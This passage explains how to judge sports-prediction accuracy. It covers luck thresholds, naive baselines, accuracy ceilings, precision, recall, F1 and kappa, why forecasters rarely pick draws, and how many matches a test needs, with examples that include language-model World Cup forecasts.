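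For 104 matches, the binomial thresholds are 57.7 percent with two equally likely outcomes, 41.3 percent with three and 16.3 percent with nine. With nine outcomes, luck can add only about five points to a guesser's expected accuracy of 11.1 percent, compared with about eight points for two or three outcomes. But five points is nearly half of 11.1 percent, so a claim to be "50 percent better than guessing" is weaker evidence when there are many possible outcomes.

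For football, this calculation should start from the naive baseline rather than 1/K. Always picking the most common World Cup result is right 45.2 percent of the time, so a predictor that was right 45 percent of the time would pass the 41.3 percent threshold without beating that rule. Starting from 45.2 percent raises the threshold to 52.9 percent, which all seven models in LLM-SoccerArena exceeded. For exact scores, starting from the naive baseline of 13.5 percent gives a threshold of 19.2 percent, which none of them reached.

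### Comparing predictors that use different labels

To rank two predictors, an analyst should score them on the same matches with the same outcome categories. If one predictor uses finer categories, the analyst can merge them to match the other's. For example, the analyst can add up exact-score probabilities to get the probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win, then add the last two to get the probability that the home team doesn't win. The analyst can't recover the finer probabilities from the merged ones, because a 45 percent chance of a home win could come from many different sets of score probabilities.

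The analyst should add up the probabilities of all scores that give the same result before choosing a pick. Liang's goals model was much less accurate when the pick came from the single most likely score.

Reports often give only an accuracy percentage, which can't be converted. A reader can still compare each figure with the naive baseline for its own labels and matches, which helps to show whether the predictor has any skill. But the margins over those baselines can't be used to rank the two predictors, since the imaginary predictor's margin ranged from −1.0 to +8.1 points with the same 1,000 picks. One advertisement could truthfully call it 67.6 percent accurate and another 51.5 percent, and a reader would think the first described a much better predictor.

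## Estimating the highest accuracy an even contest allows

Even a perfect forecaster gets matches wrong. Imagine someone who knows the true probability of every outcome but not the result. The best pick is the outcome with the highest probability, and the chance of being right equals that probability. Over many matches, the forecaster's expected accuracy is therefore the average of the highest probability in each match. This is the accuracy ceiling:

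ceiling = average of max(*p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₖ) over all matches

Suppose a contest has two outcomes, and half the matches have a 52 percent favourite while the other half have a 60 percent favourite. Always picking the favourite gives the highest expected accuracy, which is (52 + 60)/2, or 56 percent. A predictor with 55 percent accuracy is within one point of that ceiling, even though it is only five points better than a coin toss.

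In a football match with a 37 percent chance of a home win, 27 percent of a draw and 36 percent of an away win, the best pick is a home win, which will be wrong 63 percent of the time. If every match in a league had these probabilities, the highest accuracy a predictor could expect would be 37 percent.

The ceiling is an expected value, so a predictor can exceed it by luck. Over 100 matches with a 56 percent ceiling, a perfect forecaster would get more than 60 right nearly one time in five and fewer than 50 right about one time in ten.

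The ceiling also depends on what a forecaster can know at the time. Suppose a two-outcome match is even until the teams announce their line-ups, which then make one side or the other a 60 percent favourite. The ceiling is 50 percent before the announcement and 60 percent after it.

### When a calibrated forecaster is right half the time

A forecaster is calibrated if outcomes given a 60 percent chance happen 60 percent of the time, and likewise for every other figure. With two outcomes, a calibrated forecaster who gives one side a probability *p* has a chance of max(*p*, 1 − *p*) of picking the winner. This is 50 percent plus the distance between *p* and 50 percent, so over many matches:

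expected accuracy = 50% + average distance of *p* from 50%

A distance can't be negative, so the average is zero only if every distance is zero. A calibrated forecaster therefore has an expected accuracy of exactly 50 percent only if they forecast 50 percent every time. If a forecaster regularly gives favourites a 60 percent chance of winning and only half of them win over a long series, the forecasts are not calibrated.

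A calibrated forecast of 50 percent doesn't mean the contest is even. Someone who knows nothing about two teams and always says 50 percent is calibrated as long as each label wins half the time, even if an expert could easily predict most of the winners.

With three possible outcomes, a calibrated forecaster's expected accuracy is still the average of the highest probability it gives in each match, but the minimum is 33.3 percent instead of 50 percent.

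### Estimates from season records

Nobody knows the true probabilities in real matches, so analysts have to estimate the highest achievable accuracy. One method uses the spread of teams' season records. The best teams would win almost all their games and the worst almost none if skill decided every game, whereas most teams would finish near 50 percent if every game were a coin toss.

Zimmermann (2015), in *Exploring chance in NCAA basketball*, describes how an analyst named Burke used this idea for the National Football League (NFL), the main American football league:

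1. Choose a share *c* of games for chance to decide.
2. Give each imaginary team a random strength.
3. Toss a coin for the winner in a share *c* of the games, and let the stronger team win the rest.
4. Simulate thousands of seasons and compare the spread of win percentages with the real one.
5. Try other values of *c* and keep the one that fits best.

Someone who always picks the stronger team gets all the games decided by skill right and half of those decided by luck. If *c* is the share decided by luck, the highest possible accuracy is (1 − *c*) + *c*/2. Burke's best fit for the NFL was a *c* of 52.5 percent, which gives a ceiling of 73.75 percent.

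Weissbock and Inkpen (2014), in *Combining Textual Pre-game Reports and Statistical Data for Predicting Success*, applied the method to the National Hockey League after failing to predict its games with more than 60 percent accuracy. Between 2005–06 and 2011–12, teams' win percentages had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. The simulated standard deviation was 30 points when skill decided every game and 5.3 when chance did. In the simulation that fit best, chance decided 76 percent of games, which limits prediction accuracy to 62 percent.

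The limit on accuracy leaves little room for a predictor to show skill, because always picking the home team was right about 56 percent of the time. The best model in the study reached 60.25 percent, but it was tested on only about 240 games, so luck could easily have moved that figure three points in either direction.

The mixture model unrealistically assumes that the stronger team has the same chance of winning every game. With *c* at 76 percent, that chance is 62 percent, whether the two teams are nearly equal or are the best and worst in the league.

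If the favourite's chance instead grows with the gap in strength, the same NHL records imply a lower ceiling. A rough calculation goes as follows:

- The observed variance of win percentages is 0.09², or 0.0081.
- Coin tosses over an 82-game season would produce a variance of 0.25/82, or 0.0030.
- The remaining 0.0051 reflects real differences between teams, with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points.
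- The difference between two random teams then has a standard deviation of about 10 points. If team strengths follow a bell curve, its average size is about 8 points.

The favourite would therefore win about 58 percent of games on neutral ice. Home advantage raises the highest possible accuracy to about 59 percent. The season records don't show that advantage because every team plays half its games at home.

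Zimmermann objects to the test of fit and to the simulation's assumption that each team meets a fair mix of opponents. An NFL team played only 16 regular-season games in a league of 32 teams. In US college basketball, more than 340 teams play at most 40 games each, many of them within their own conference, and teams try to fill the rest of their schedules with easy wins. A fairly strong team can therefore have a poor record because its opponents were even stronger.

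For the 2008 college season, matching the share of teams that won half their games gave an accuracy ceiling of 79 percent, while fitting the whole distribution of win percentages gave 73.75 percent. A standard statistical test rejected neither simulated curve, even though both looked unlike the real one, so passing such a test is weak evidence that the ceiling is right.

Zimmermann instead grouped teams with similar statistics and counted the results for each pairing of groups, separating home and away games. In 2008, for example, home teams from one group won 232 of 280 games against visitors from another, so always picking the home team would have been right 82.9 percent of the time. Averaging over all the pairings gave accuracy limits of 71.3 to 74.7 percent for the 2008 to 2013 seasons.

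One real prediction method was right in 73.1 percent of games in 2012, above that year's limit of 72.6 percent. Teams within a group differ in strength, so a predictor that can tell them apart may do better than one that knows only the groups. Choosing groups that reproduced the season's records more closely raised the 2012 limit to 75.7 percent.

### Estimates from betting odds

Betting odds give a more direct estimate because, once the analyst removes the bookmaker's margin, they imply a probability for each outcome of each match. The analyst then averages the highest probability from each match. If four two-outcome matches have favourites at 51, 55, 62 and 70 percent, the estimated maximum accuracy is 59.5 percent.

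*Is the performance of my deep network too good to be true?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) uses the same calculation to check whether image-recognition programs have reached the limit of their task. It estimates the Bayes error, which is the lowest expected error rate any method could achieve. When there are two possible outcomes, the Bayes error is the less likely outcome's probability, averaged over all cases, and the highest expected accuracy is 1 minus this error. The method needs only the outcome probabilities for each case, without a predictive model or any other information about the cases.

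If the probabilities are accurate, the main uncertainty is whether the sample represents the competition as a whole. According to a formula from Ishida and colleagues, an estimate from 2,660 independent two-outcome matches falls within 1.3 percentage points of the true figure at least 95 percent of the time. With 104 matches, the margin is 6.7 points.

Random errors in the probabilities inflate the estimated accuracy ceiling, most of all in even contests. Suppose every match is truly 50–50, but the odds give one side a 45 percent chance half the time and a 55 percent chance the other half. The errors cancel out in that side's average probability, but the favourite always appears to have a 55 percent chance, so the estimated ceiling is 55 percent instead of 50. For a true 70 percent favourite, errors of the same size would not bias the estimate, because 65 and 75 average to 70.

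Ishida and colleagues show that the bias disappears if the analyst knows which outcome is more likely in each case, but in an even sporting contest the analyst usually doesn't know this.

Missing information has the opposite effect. If the odds are calibrated but leave out a useful fact, such as an injury the public doesn't know about, the average top probability is the accuracy we should expect from picking the bookmaker's favourites. Someone who knew about the injury could do better. Odds can contain both kinds of error, so the average top probability may be above or below the true ceiling.

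### Estimates from team strengths

A third method estimates how strong each team is, then calculates how often the better one should win. In *How Often Does the Best Team Win?*, Lopez, Matthews and Baumer (2017) did this for four North American leagues using odds from 2006 to 2016. In their model, each game's odds depend on home advantage and the difference in strength between the teams, and strengths can change from week to week. They then drew 1,000 random pairs of teams from each league and calculated the better team's chance of winning.

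On neutral ground, the better team's median chance of winning was 67 percent in the National Basketball Association (NBA), 64 in the NFL, 57 in the NHL and 56 in Major League Baseball (MLB). The accuracy ceiling is the mean chance rather than the median, and it equals 1 minus half the paper's parity index. That index is 1 when every game is a coin toss and 0 when every result is certain. The table compares the resulting ceilings with the mixture estimates.

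| League | Mixture of skill and chance (%) | Team strengths, neutral ground (%) | Team strengths, better team at home (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | – | 67 | 76.5 |
| NFL | 73.75 | 65 | 72.5 |
| NHL | 62 | 58 | 63.5 |
| MLB | – | 56.5 | 60.5 |

In a real season the better team plays at home about half the time, so the ceiling should lie between the last two columns. The mixture estimate therefore looks too high for the NFL. The neutral figure for the NHL matches the rough calculation from season records above.

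These results depend on how accurate the odds are. Lopez and colleagues compared the odds with actual results in groups of games and found no significant mismatch. In their summary figures, however, the odds implied that NHL home teams would win 56.5 percent of games, but they won only 54.8 percent. Over about 13,000 games, that gap is roughly four times the standard error. Some of the gap could be the bookmaker's margin, if the summary figures still include it.

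*Luck is Hard to Beat* (Aoki, Assunção and Vaz de Melo, 2017) estimated NBA team strengths from game scores and team characteristics such as salaries and player ratings. In the five seasons from 2012 to 2016, the weaker team won 36 percent of games, so picking the stronger team would have been right about 64 percent of the time. The weaker team won 27 percent of its away games and 45 percent of its home games. The 64 percent comes from one set of strength estimates, so a forecaster with better information could beat it.

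Aoki and colleagues also calculated a skill coefficient for 1,503 seasons in four sports. It measures how much of the spread in final standings exceeds what luck would produce, and its maximum is 1. For the NBA it was always above 0.95, even though the weaker team won more than a third of individual games. Luck largely averages out over a long season, so a high skill coefficient doesn't mean that single games are easy to predict.

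### How selection makes a contest even

The accuracy ceiling depends on which matches are played, so the same game can have a low ceiling in one set of matches and a high one in another. By contrast, Gilbert and Wells (2018), in *Ludometrics*, define the luck in a game by what would happen if its players met at random, even if some of them never actually play each other. They point out that online matchmaking gives every player a win rate near 50 percent, but that this doesn't make the games pure luck, because a professional would still easily beat a novice if the system paired them.

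The matchmaker in *CHAMP* starts with ten players who have similar ratings. It gives each possible team assignment a fairness score of 1 − 2|*y* − 0.5|, where *y* is one team's predicted chance of winning. A 50 percent chance scores 1, and a 70 percent chance scores 0.6. The matchmaker uses the highest-scoring assignment.

This makes the matchmaker's own predictor look poor. A calibrated predictor whose forecasts are all close to 50 percent can't be right much more than half the time. But the matches may still be uneven in ways it doesn't detect. Suppose it rates every match 50–50, but one side really has a 65 percent chance each time, equally often the first team and the second. Its accuracy would be 50 percent, while the highest possible accuracy would be 65 percent.

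An analyst can also create an even contest by selecting matches after the fact. In LLM-SoccerArena, Schröder and colleagues asked the language models for an overall confidence level, separate from the result probabilities. Because the models used the scale differently, the researchers ranked the forecasts by confidence within each combination of model, web access and order of answering. Accuracy was 49.8 percent in the lowest-confidence group and 73.1 percent in the highest.

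The same models can look weak when judged only on their low-confidence forecasts and excellent when judged only on their high-confidence ones. Confidence can be low because the teams are well matched or because the model has little information about them, so the 49.8 percent accuracy on low-confidence forecasts is not an estimate of the highest accuracy possible for those matches.

Even without deliberate selection, competitions differ in how uneven their matches are. At the 2026 World Cup, the language models tested by Wang, Bian and colleagues averaged 63.9 percent accuracy, and backing the bookmaker's favourite was about as accurate. In Serie A, backing the favourite was only 54.8 percent accurate. A predictor with 60 percent accuracy would do worse than backing the favourite at the World Cup but better in Serie A.

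### TrueSkill and TrueSkill 2

Low accuracy alone doesn't show that a contest is even. TrueSkill predicted only 52 percent of Halo 5 matches correctly, which could be mistaken for evidence that matchmaking had made the matches too even for any predictor to do much better.

That conclusion would have been wrong, because the new system in *TrueSkill 2* reached 68 percent. It uses each player's kill count, tendency to quit, experience, squad membership and skill in other game modes.

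The ceiling for these matches was therefore at least about 68 percent, unless the new system's figure was inflated by luck or by information from the matches being predicted. Apart from sampling error, the accuracy of any properly tested predictor sets a lower limit on the ceiling but not an upper limit, because a better predictor may be possible.

In a more recent example, *CHAMP* compares several predictors on the same matches from a team battle game, training them on earlier matches and testing them on later ones. In the game's League mode, logistic regression, a simple statistical method, was right 50.4 percent of the time. The most elaborate neural network, which also used players' records in other modes, reached 56.9 percent. In Elite mode, for top experts, the figures were 59.1 and 67.7 percent.

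The Elite result is surprising because those players are very close in skill. *CHAMP* suggests that small advantages grow quickly at that level, so matches between players of similar ability can still be predictable. League accuracy may be lower because an earlier version of the matchmaker was already choosing the most balanced teams there.

When a predictor scores close to 50 percent, an analyst can test whether the contest is too even to predict better by adding new kinds of information. If accuracy improves, the original score was below the highest possible. If it doesn't, the contest may be even, or the predictor may still lack useful information.

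### Position between floor and ceiling

With a naive baseline as the floor and an estimate of the ceiling, an analyst can calculate how much of the available improvement a predictor achieves:

position = (accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The imaginary predictor from the table of 1,000 matches has 51.5 percent accuracy and a floor of 44 percent. If the ceiling were 55 percent, the predictor would be 68 percent of the way from the floor to the ceiling (7.5/11).

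For Pitcan's goals model in Serie A, with the base-rate forecaster's accuracy as the floor and the betting market's as the ceiling, the position is:

(53.4 − 40.6) / (54.8 − 40.6) = 12.8 / 14.2 ≈ 90 percent

The model thus achieves about 90 percent of the market's improvement over the base rates. This describes its performance better than "53.4 percent accurate", which sounds only slightly better than a coin toss.

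However, the market's accuracy is only a proxy for the ceiling. Nobody has shown that the market's favourites are always the most likely outcomes, and a forecaster with private information about injuries or training might beat it. If the true ceiling were 57 percent, the model's position would fall to 78 percent. The comparison also puts the model at a disadvantage, because the closing odds reflect late team news that the model doesn't receive.

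Pitcan argues that accuracy on three-way results is near a ceiling. The new study had nine more seasons of data and better methods than the 2018 study, but accuracy rose by only 0.4 points. This suggests that past scores can't improve accuracy much further. The small gain is weaker evidence about other kinds of information, as the TrueSkill case shows, and Pitcan expects any remaining advantage to come from player data.

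The position is also sensitive to the estimated ceiling when the floor and ceiling are close together, as they are in an even contest. Weissbock and Inkpen's best hockey model was 60.25 percent accurate, with a floor of 56 percent. Its position is 71 percent with their ceiling of 62 percent, but 142 percent with the 59 percent ceiling from the rough calculation.

A position above 100 percent means the ceiling estimate is too low, the predictor was lucky or something is wrong with the test. Ishida and colleagues warn that an error rate below the Bayes error may be a sign of overfitting to the test data, which can happen when researchers keep adjusting a program until it does well on the same cases. Leaked information is another possibility. Weissbock and Inkpen mention a neural network that used yards gained, rushing yards, turnovers and time of possession to predict NFL games with 78.6 percent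 accuracy, well above the ceilings in the table. Before accepting that result, a judge would need to know whether those statistics came from earlier games or from the games being predicted.

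## Reading precision and recall for each outcome

Precision and recall describe how a predictor handles each outcome, which a single accuracy figure can't show. Precision is the share of the predictor's picks for an outcome that were right, and recall is the share of that outcome's actual occurrences that it picked. In the table of 1,000 matches, the imaginary predictor picked a draw 40 times and was right 15 times, so its precision for draws is 37.5 percent. There were 260 draws, so its recall for draws is 5.8 percent.

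### What an ignorant predictor scores

If a predictor's picks are unrelated to the results, its precision for each outcome will be about equal to that outcome's base rate, however often it picks that outcome. For example, visitors win 30 percent of all matches, so they also win about 30 percent of the matches in which this predictor picks them.

If a predictor's picks are unrelated to the results, its recall for an outcome equals how often it picks that outcome. If it picks the visitors in 32 percent of all matches, it also picks them in about 32 percent of the matches they win. Someone who always picks the home side can get 100 percent recall and 44 percent precision for home wins without knowing anything about the teams.

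The F1 score combines the two measures:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This is the harmonic mean, which stays closer to the lower of the two figures than an ordinary average does. For an ignorant predictor, it equals 2*bq*/(*b* + *q*), where *b* is the outcome's base rate and *q* is the share of picks that go to it. The table compares the imaginary predictor with an ignorant one that picks each outcome equally often.

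| Outcome | Precision (%) | Base rate (%) | Recall (%) | Share of picks (%) | F1 | Ignorant F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | 53.9 | 44 | 78.4 | 64 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Draw | 37.5 | 26 | 5.8 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Away win | 48.4 | 30 | 51.7 | 32 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

Dividing precision by the base rate gives the same ratio as dividing recall by the share of picks. Both compare the number of correct picks with the number that random picks would get right. The predictor gets 345 home wins right, against about 282 for random picks, 15 draws against about 10, and 155 away wins against 96. Its 78.4 percent recall for home wins is the highest figure in the table, in large part because it picks home wins so often. It gets 23 percent more home wins right than random picks would, and 61 percent more away wins.

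The precision for draws is based on only 40 picks. Picking 40 matches at random would give at least as high a precision about one time in 14. If five of the 15 correctly picked draws had ended differently, the precision would be 25 percent, just below the base rate. Changing five results would shift the precision for home wins by less than one percentage point.

Another weakness of F1 for a single outcome is that a predictor can score well by always picking that outcome. The predictor's F1 of 0.64 for home wins is barely above the 0.61 from always picking the home side. Always picking a draw gives an F1 of 0.41 for draws, four times the predictor's score. A low F1 for draws may only mean that a predictor seldom picks them.

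### Macro-F1, macro recall and kappa

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the three outcomes' F1 scores, so each outcome has the same weight. The imaginary predictor scores 0.41. Always picking the home side scores 0.20, because its F1 is 0.61 for home wins and zero for the other two outcomes.

That comparison overstates the predictor's advantage, because always picking the home side has one of the lowest macro-F1 scores of any naive rule, even though it has the highest accuracy. Guessing in proportion to the base rates gives F1 scores of 0.44, 0.26 and 0.30, which average 0.33. No other rule that ignores the details of the match has a higher expected macro-F1. The predictor's lead over the best naive rule is therefore 0.08, rather than 0.21.

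Macro recall, also called balanced accuracy, avoids this problem. An ignorant predictor's recall for each outcome equals the share of its picks that go to that outcome. These shares add up to 100 percent, so with three outcomes the recalls always average 33.3 percent. The imaginary predictor's macro recall is 45.3 percent. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) notes that macro recall treats all outcomes equally in a strict sense, while macro-F1 doesn't strictly correct for chance. It also finds no clear reason to prefer weighted F1, which weights each outcome by its frequency, to accuracy.

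Readers should check how an author calculated macro-F1. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) compares two formulas that share the name. One averages the F1 scores, while the other averages precision and recall, then combines those averages. The imaginary predictor scores 0.41 with the first and 0.46 with the second. In simulated data, the rank correlation between the two formulas was 0.69, so they can rank predictors differently.

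The imaginary predictor's scores resemble those of a real one. In *Predicting soccer matches with complex networks and machine learning* (2024), a random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 55.0 percent accuracy, 46.0 percent macro recall and a macro-F1 of 0.41. Without draws, the same method reached 71.4 percent, 66.5 percent and 0.67. Part of the improvement comes from having fewer outcomes, since guessing without match information gives a macro recall of 50 percent when there are only two. But the forest's macro recall was 33 percent of the way from the guessing score to a perfect one without draws, and only 19 percent of the way with them.

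Cohen's kappa corrects accuracy for chance. *We Need to Talk About Classification Evaluation Metrics in NLP* (2024) gives the formula:

kappa = (accuracy − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the accuracy expected if someone randomly shuffled the predictor's picks, which is 38.8 percent for the imaginary predictor. Its kappa is therefore (51.5 − 38.8)/(100 − 38.8), or about 0.21. According to *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015), researchers first used kappa to compare human raters. Here it measures agreement between the predictor's picks and the actual results.

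Any rule that uses no information about the match has an expected kappa of zero, however many outcomes there are. But a predictor with a positive kappa can still be less accurate than the naive baseline. Suppose another predictor picks each result as often as it occurs and is right 42 percent of the time. Its chance agreement is 35.1 percent, so its kappa is 0.11, but always picking the home side would be right more often.

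*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* also warns that an error can sometimes raise kappa. Suppose a predictor picks the home side in 100 matches, of which 98 are home wins and two are draws. Its kappa is zero. Now add a match that the predictor calls a draw but the visitors win. This error raises kappa to 0.24, because it lowers chance agreement more than it lowers accuracy. Such cases need very uneven base rates. In the table of 1,000 matches, adding any single error would lower the predictor's kappa.

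### Why a good predictor seldom picks a draw

A draw can be the most likely result only if its probability is above one third. If the draw's probability is lower, the two sides' chances of winning add up to more than two thirds, so at least one of them is above one third.

Few matches have a draw probability as high as one third, even when the teams are equal. Shelopugin and Sirotkin give two examples of evenly matched teams. A draw has a 29.1 percent chance in the example where few goals are likely and a 23.4 percent chance in the one where more are. In the simple Poisson model, the chance of a draw between equal teams reaches one third only if each team averages fewer than about 0.9 goals.

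Diniz, Izbicki and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing probabilistic predictive models applied to football*, work through a Brazilian league match between Grêmio and Atlético-PR. Grêmio had won six, drawn two and lost one at home, while Atlético had won two, drawn three and lost four away. The method adds one to each count, turns each team's record into probabilities and averages the two teams' probabilities for each outcome. This gives a 50 percent chance of a home win, 29 percent of a draw and 21 percent of an away win, so the prediction is a home win.

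If these probabilities were exactly right for 100 such matches, about 29 would end in draws, and the predictor would miss them all. Its recall for draws would be zero even though its probabilities were right, and picking more draws would lower its accuracy.

Low recall for draws is a fault if the predictor gives them too little probability. *Bayesian weighted discrete-time dynamic models for association football prediction* (2025) says that Poisson goal models often do this. One remedy is to multiply every score's probability by 1 − *ω* and share the remaining *ω* among the drawn scores. If a model gives draws 25 percent and the right figure is 28 percent, *ω* is 0.04. The correction improves the probabilities, but the predictor still won't pick a draw at 28 percent, because a win for one side will be more likely.

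Recall doesn't show whether a predictor underrates draws or rates them correctly but rarely picks them. A better first check is to add up the draw probabilities and compare the total with the number of draws, as *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2026) does for forecasts derived from five bookmakers' odds. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) reports that four language models gave draws an average probability of 22.7 to 23.8 percent, close to the betting market's 22.9 percent.

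A model can pick more draws while giving them a lower average probability. Schröder and colleagues found that asking a model for its probabilities before its predicted score, rather than after, raised the share of predicted scores that were draws by about four percentage points but lowered the average draw probability by 0.2 points.

Better information about the matches can raise F1 without lowering accuracy. *Combining Machine Learning and Human Experts to Predict Match Outcomes in Football* (2020) tested a model that used the text of newspaper match previews. Without the text, the model's F1 was 10 percent lower and its accuracy 7 percent lower.

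### Twelve Chinese models at the World Cup

*12个国产AI猜了100场球* ("12 Chinese AI models guessed 100 matches"; Liu Jia 刘佳, 2026), a July report for the business news outlet Yicai, clearly shows the draw problem. Twelve models, including DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, each picked a win, draw or loss in the first 100 matches of the 2026 World Cup. They were right in 788 of 1,200 picks, or 65.7 percent, while human users averaged 58.9 percent.

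All twelve models were wrong in 15 matches, and 11 of those were draws. In the other four, the less favoured side won. Liu describes draws and upsets as a shared blind spot.

Wang, Bian and colleagues count 26 draws among the same 100 matches, using the score after 90 minutes. If Yicai's figures follow the same rule, the twelve models all missed the same 42 percent of the draws but only 5 percent of the other matches. Excellent forecasters could produce this pattern too, so it isn't necessarily a sign of weakness. If all twelve models had picked the most likely result every time, and that was never a draw, every one would have missed all 26 draws.

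Spain's 0–0 draw with Cape Verde is one of the 11. Wang, Gui and colleagues report that the betting market had given Spain an 89.1 percent chance of winning, and that all 13 of their AI systems predicted a Spanish win by three or four goals. A forecaster who picked a draw would have been right, but it would have been a poor choice given the information available.

The round-by-round figures from Wang, Bian and colleagues imply that always picking the bookmaker's favourite was right in 67 of these 100 matches, slightly more than the twelve models' average. That rule misses every draw, so missed draws don't explain why the models did slightly worse on average. An analyst would need the models' probabilities to find out whether they underrated draws, and the Yicai figures cover only their picks.

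### Making a predictor pick more draws

Developers often treat low recall for an outcome as a problem to fix in training. Class weights penalize mistakes on the less common outcomes more heavily. Oversampling adds examples of those outcomes by repeating real ones or making artificial ones, as the popular method SMOTE does. Undersampling removes examples of the common outcomes.

Suppose a match has a 45 percent chance of a home win, 28 percent of a draw and 27 percent of an away win. Weighting each outcome by 1 divided by its base rate roughly divides these chances by the base rates, 0.44, 0.26 and 0.30, and rescales them to total 100 percent. The forecast becomes 34, 36 and 30 percent, so the pick changes from a home win to a draw. The actual chances haven't changed, so picking a draw has a 28 percent chance of being right, compared with 45 percent for a home win.

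The next table shows the effect of such a change on the imaginary predictor, with 200 home picks in close matches switched to draws. Of those matches, 82 were home wins, 58 were draws and 60 were away wins.

| Measure | Original picks | With 200 more draw picks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 51.5 | 49.1 |
| Precision for draws (%) | 37.5 | 30.4 |
| Recall for draws (%) | 5.8 | 28.1 |
| Macro recall (%) | 45.3 | 46.5 |
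| Macro-F1 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Kappa | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The predictor loses 82 correct home picks and gains 58 correct draw picks. Its macro-F1 rises by 0.05, even though it has no new information about the teams. A developer who reported only macro-F1 could present this change as an improvement.

Experiments on other kinds of data also show gains in F1. *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (2026) covers 45 prediction tasks in which one class is less common. Moving the threshold at which a model predicts that class raised F1 by an average of 0.059, with gains in 138 of 180 comparisons. The gain from SMOTE ranged from 0.005 for logistic regression to 0.170 for a simple neural network.

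Rebalancing often distorts the predicted probabilities, yet none of the 71 empirical studies examined in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of the method, reports a measure of calibration. The review describes work by Goorbergh and colleagues, who found that rebalancing made logistic regression strongly overestimate the chance of the rarer outcome. It didn't improve the models' ability to rank cases by risk, and moving the threshold balanced the two kinds of error at least as well.

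*Tipping the Balance* (2026), which re-examines published medical prediction tasks, also found that rebalancing often harmed calibration. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026), the harm grew with heavier oversampling of the rarer class. A simple formula can repair the probabilities after undersampling. In the football example above, multiplying 34, 36 and 30 by the base rates and rescaling gives back 45, 28 and 27. The formula doesn't work for SMOTE, because its artificial examples change the rarer class's features as well as its apparent frequency.

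Most of this evidence comes from medicine, fraud and credit, where there are two outcomes and one is often very rare. Draws are much more common, so the damage in football may be smaller. Even so, a developer who wants more draw picks can change the rule for choosing a pick and leave the probabilities alone. If the probabilities are accurate, dividing each one by its base rate and picking the largest result gives the highest expected macro recall, while picking the largest probability gives the highest expected accuracy.

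### Equal outcomes or equal matches

The case for macro-averages is strongest when missing a rare outcome has serious consequences. *A weighted-likelihood framework for class imbalance in Bayesian prediction models* (2025) gives a simulated example with two outcomes. An ordinary model had 88 percent accuracy but identified only 15 percent of the rarer cases. Weighting raised that share to 69 percent and balanced accuracy from 57 to 69 percent, but lowered accuracy to 68 percent. The paper concludes that the original model was poor and the weighted one better.

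If the rarer cases are patients with a treatable disease, that conclusion may be right. But the published figures imply that these cases made up about 13 percent of the data, so a rule that never predicted them would have been about 87 percent accurate. The weighted model makes many more mistakes than that rule, and whether finding more of the rarer cases justifies them depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

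Macro recall gives the three outcomes equal weight, so in football a correctly picked draw counts for more than a correctly picked home win, because draws are rarer. With 440 home wins and 260 draws, each correct draw pick adds 1.7 times as much to macro recall as a correct home pick. This suits someone who needs to identify all three results equally well, such as a developer testing whether a model can recognise draws at all. Accuracy is the better measure for someone who wants the most correct picks over a season, since they have no reason to count a draw more than a home win.

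Publishing the recall and base rate for each outcome lets readers calculate either accuracy or macro recall. Accuracy is the sum of each recall multiplied by its base rate, which is 51.5 percent for the imaginary predictor. Macro recall is the average of the three recalls, which is 45.3 percent. A reader who thinks missing a draw is twice as bad as missing a home win can weight the recalls accordingly.

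## Testing whether an edge over the baseline is more than luck

The hypothetical predictor got 515 of 1,000 matches right, 75 more than someone who always picks the home side. A predictor with no real advantage would sometimes beat this baseline by luck, so an evaluator has to work out how large a lead luck could produce over 1,000 matches.

### The standard error of an accuracy

A measured accuracy varies around the predictor's true accuracy, which is the share of matches it would get right in the long run. If the true accuracy is *a* and the *n* matches are independent, the typical size of that variation is the standard error:

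standard error = √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*)

In about 95 percent of samples, the measured accuracy falls within two standard errors of the true accuracy. For the imaginary predictor, the standard error is √(0.515 × 0.485/1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. Its result is therefore consistent with a true accuracy from about 48 to 55 percent.

Pitcan applies the same formula to the 2018 paper. With 218 matches, the standard error is about 3.4 points. The paper's three-way accuracies ran from 47.2 to 53.0 percent, a spread of less than two standard errors. Pitcan concludes that these accuracies don't support any ranking of the classifiers.

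### How many matches a test needs

A test can also miss a predictor that is better than guessing. Over 104 matches with two outcomes, a predictor with a true accuracy of 55 percent exceeds the 57.7 percent threshold for lucky guessing only about one time in four. A test's power is its chance of detecting a real edge of a given size, and researchers often aim for 80 percent.

If the baseline's accuracy is *p*₀ and the predictor's true accuracy is *p*₁, the number of matches needed is about

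*n* = [(1.645√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

The 1.645 gives a predictor with no edge at most a 5 percent chance of passing, and the 0.842 gives the test 80 percent power. The test is one-sided, so it looks only for predictors better than the baseline. The table uses a baseline of 50 percent, a Serie A season of 380 matches and a World Cup of 104.

| True accuracy (%) | Matches needed | Serie A seasons | World Cups |
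|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 3,900 | 10 | 37 |
| 55 | 620 | 1.6 | 6 |
| 60 | 150 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

Halving a predictor's edge over the baseline roughly quadruples the number of matches needed to detect it. With one season of 380 matches, the predictor needs a true accuracy of about 56.4 percent for the test to have 80 percent power. With one World Cup, it needs about 62 percent. If the best possible accuracy is 56 percent, even a predictor that achieves it needs about 430 matches for the same power.

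### Comparing predictor and baseline on the same matches

The baseline's accuracy also varies from sample to sample. In football, for example, always picking the home side is more accurate in a season with many home wins. Such a season usually also helps a predictor that favours home teams, so comparing the predictor with the baseline on the same matches removes much of this shared variation.

| | "Always home" right | "Always home" wrong |
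|---|---|---|
| **Predictor right** | 345 | 170 |
| **Predictor wrong** | 95 | 390 |

The predictor and the baseline were both right in 345 matches and both wrong in 390. Only the other 265, in which exactly one was right, are evidence of which is better. If neither had an advantage, each would be right in about half of these.

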